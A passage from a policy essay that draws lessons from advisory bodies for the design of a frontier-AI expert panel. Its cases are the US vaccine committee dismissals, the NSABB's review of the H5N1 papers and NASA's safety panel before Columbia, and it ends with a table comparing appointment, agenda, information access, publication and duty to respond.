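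In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Robert Malone, one of Kennedy's appointees, and his wife defend the dismissals. They point out that in 2021 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency removed the members of two scientific committees, and that a court rejected a lawsuit over the replacements. They are right that changing advisers isn't new, and an elected government can reasonably want to choose some of its advisers. But Murphy also objected to how Kennedy picked the new members and to their lack of qualifications, so the earlier case doesn't settle this one.

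The courts were a slow way to protect the committee. Nine months passed between the dismissals and the ruling, and almost seven months later the committee still had not met. A panel on frontier AI that was idle for that long would miss several generations of models.

Legislators could prevent much of this by giving members staggered terms, allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, and keeping members in office until qualified successors replace them. If 12 members served four-year terms and three left each year, a new president could choose half the panel within two years but could not remove everyone at once.

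### Reviewing dangerous research after the experiments

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In fall 2011 the government asked it to review two papers, one by Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. Both teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

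By the time the board got involved, both teams had finished their experiments and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The board could do nothing about the risk of an accident with the new viruses, and could only advise on how much to tell other people about making them.

In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended withholding key details of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers on H5N1 flu, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. A World Health Organization panel reached the opposite conclusion in February 2012, according to MDedge. On March 30, 2012, the NSABB reversed its advice after reading revised versions of the papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote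 of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision.

The board had better information by then. The NIH (2012), the government research agency that had funded the work, listed this as clarifications from the scientists, unpublished data on the disease and security information. Fouchier had also explained that ferrets infected through the air hadn't died. Experts should change their advice when the evidence changes, but Fouchier was clarifying experiments he had already done, so the board could have had that information in December.

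Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the March meeting's agenda and speakers to favor publication. An agency that paid for the research shouldn't choose which witnesses the board hears, though his complaint doesn't show that the new evidence was weak.

The outcome also depended on the voting rule. If the board had needed a three-quarters majority to recommend publication, Fouchier's paper would have required 14 of the 18 votes, and it received 12. The board at least published the count, which told officials that a third of its members still objected. The rules for the EU's AI panel don't guarantee that officials would get this information.

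The US government accepted the board's advice in April, and the journals published the papers in May and June. The board couldn't have stopped publication. The Dutch government used a legal power to make Fouchier get an export license before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

The US government also changed when it reviews research. According to the NSABB (2012), a policy the government released during the board's March meeting requires agencies to look for dangerous research among their funded and proposed projects. Timing would matter for an open-weight AI model too, because nobody can take back a published method or downloaded weights. Experts therefore need to see the model well before the developer is ready to release it.

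### NASA's safety panel and the loss of Columbia

In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1. Congress responded by creating the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body to advise NASA's administrator, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). The panel could examine NASA's plans and report on hazards, but it couldn't delay a launch and had no legal right to a reply.

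NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel grew more concerned about the space shuttles as they aged. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, the panel's former chair, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety. NASA was putting off upgrades and repairs to save money, although it planned to fly the shuttles for many more years. Blomberg feared that safety margins would shrink without anyone noticing when they had become too small, though he wasn't predicting an accident on the next few flights.

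In 2001 NASA had also removed two consultants and five of the panel's nine members. Some of them later told *The New York Times* that the agency had wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it had wanted younger members with more relevant skills.

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The panel hadn't predicted this, so following its advice might not have saved the crew. But the accident investigators also blamed tight budgets and schedule pressure, problems similar to those the panel had warned about.

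FlightGlobal reported that the investigators and members of Congress criticized the panel for its lack of influence. That September all nine members and two consultants resigned. Some said they were frustrated that NASA hadn't taken their concerns about the shuttle seriously enough, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003). In a statement quoted by NASA Watch (2003), Representative Ralph Hall said NASA had rarely heeded the panel's advice.

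It seems unfair to blame the panel for its lack of influence, because Congress had given it no power. Congress could have required NASA to answer each warning in writing and explain why it was safe to keep flying. A named official would then have had to defend the decision to postpone repairs, though that might not have grounded Columbia.

NASA appointed a new panel in November 2003 and let it draw on the agency's engineering and safety center for technical work, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*. Congress later required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to the administrator. The resignations probably helped bring about these changes, but advisers can resign only once, and when they do, the agency loses the people who know its problems best.

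### Five design variables

These bodies differ in who controls their membership and agenda, what information they can access, what they publish, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

| Body | Who appoints and can dismiss members | Who sets the agenda | Access to information | Publication | Must the decision-maker answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | Four governments jointly; listed grounds for removal | Statute requires budget advice and annual reports; governments can ask for more | Can gather information and do research; no power in the Act to demand documents | Advice, reasons and minutes | Yes; must give reasons for setting a different budget and reply to annual reports |
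| UK vaccine committee | Health department | Minister, for binding advice | Health agencies' data and manufacturers' submissions | Advice and minutes | Must carry out qualifying recommendations in England |
| US vaccine committee | Health secretary, who dismissed all 17 in 2025 | Mainly the CDC | CDC data and manufacturers' evidence | Open meetings and public votes | No duty to give reasons, but insurance coverage depends on its recommendations |
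| US biosecurity board | Health secretary | Government | Unpublished papers and security information | Findings and vote counts | No |
| NASA safety panel before 2003 | NASA administrator | Mainly NASA | NASA's staff, plans and facilities | Annual reports | No |

Five cases can't show how much each feature matters, because the bodies also differ in other ways. For example, Britain's climate law had support from both main parties for most of its history. But the cases do show that some features are of little use without others. NASA's panel had good access to the agency and published its findings, yet NASA could carry on as before without explaining why.

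Advisers need more protection when their advice has more legal force. A health secretary who wants to change which vaccines insurers cover has a strong reason to replace the committee that recommends them. If legislators let an expert panel block an AI model's release, developers and politicians would probably try to control the panel's membership. A panel that could only require a written answer would be a less attractive target, though its members would still need protection from dismissal.

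An expert body's right to information matters more for AI than for climate policy. The Climate Change Committee can do much of its work from public statistics on emissions, car sales and power generation, but developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models. If legislators copied the duty to respond to the committee's advice without giving an AI panel access to that evidence, the regulator might have to respond promptly to advice that was often poorly informed.
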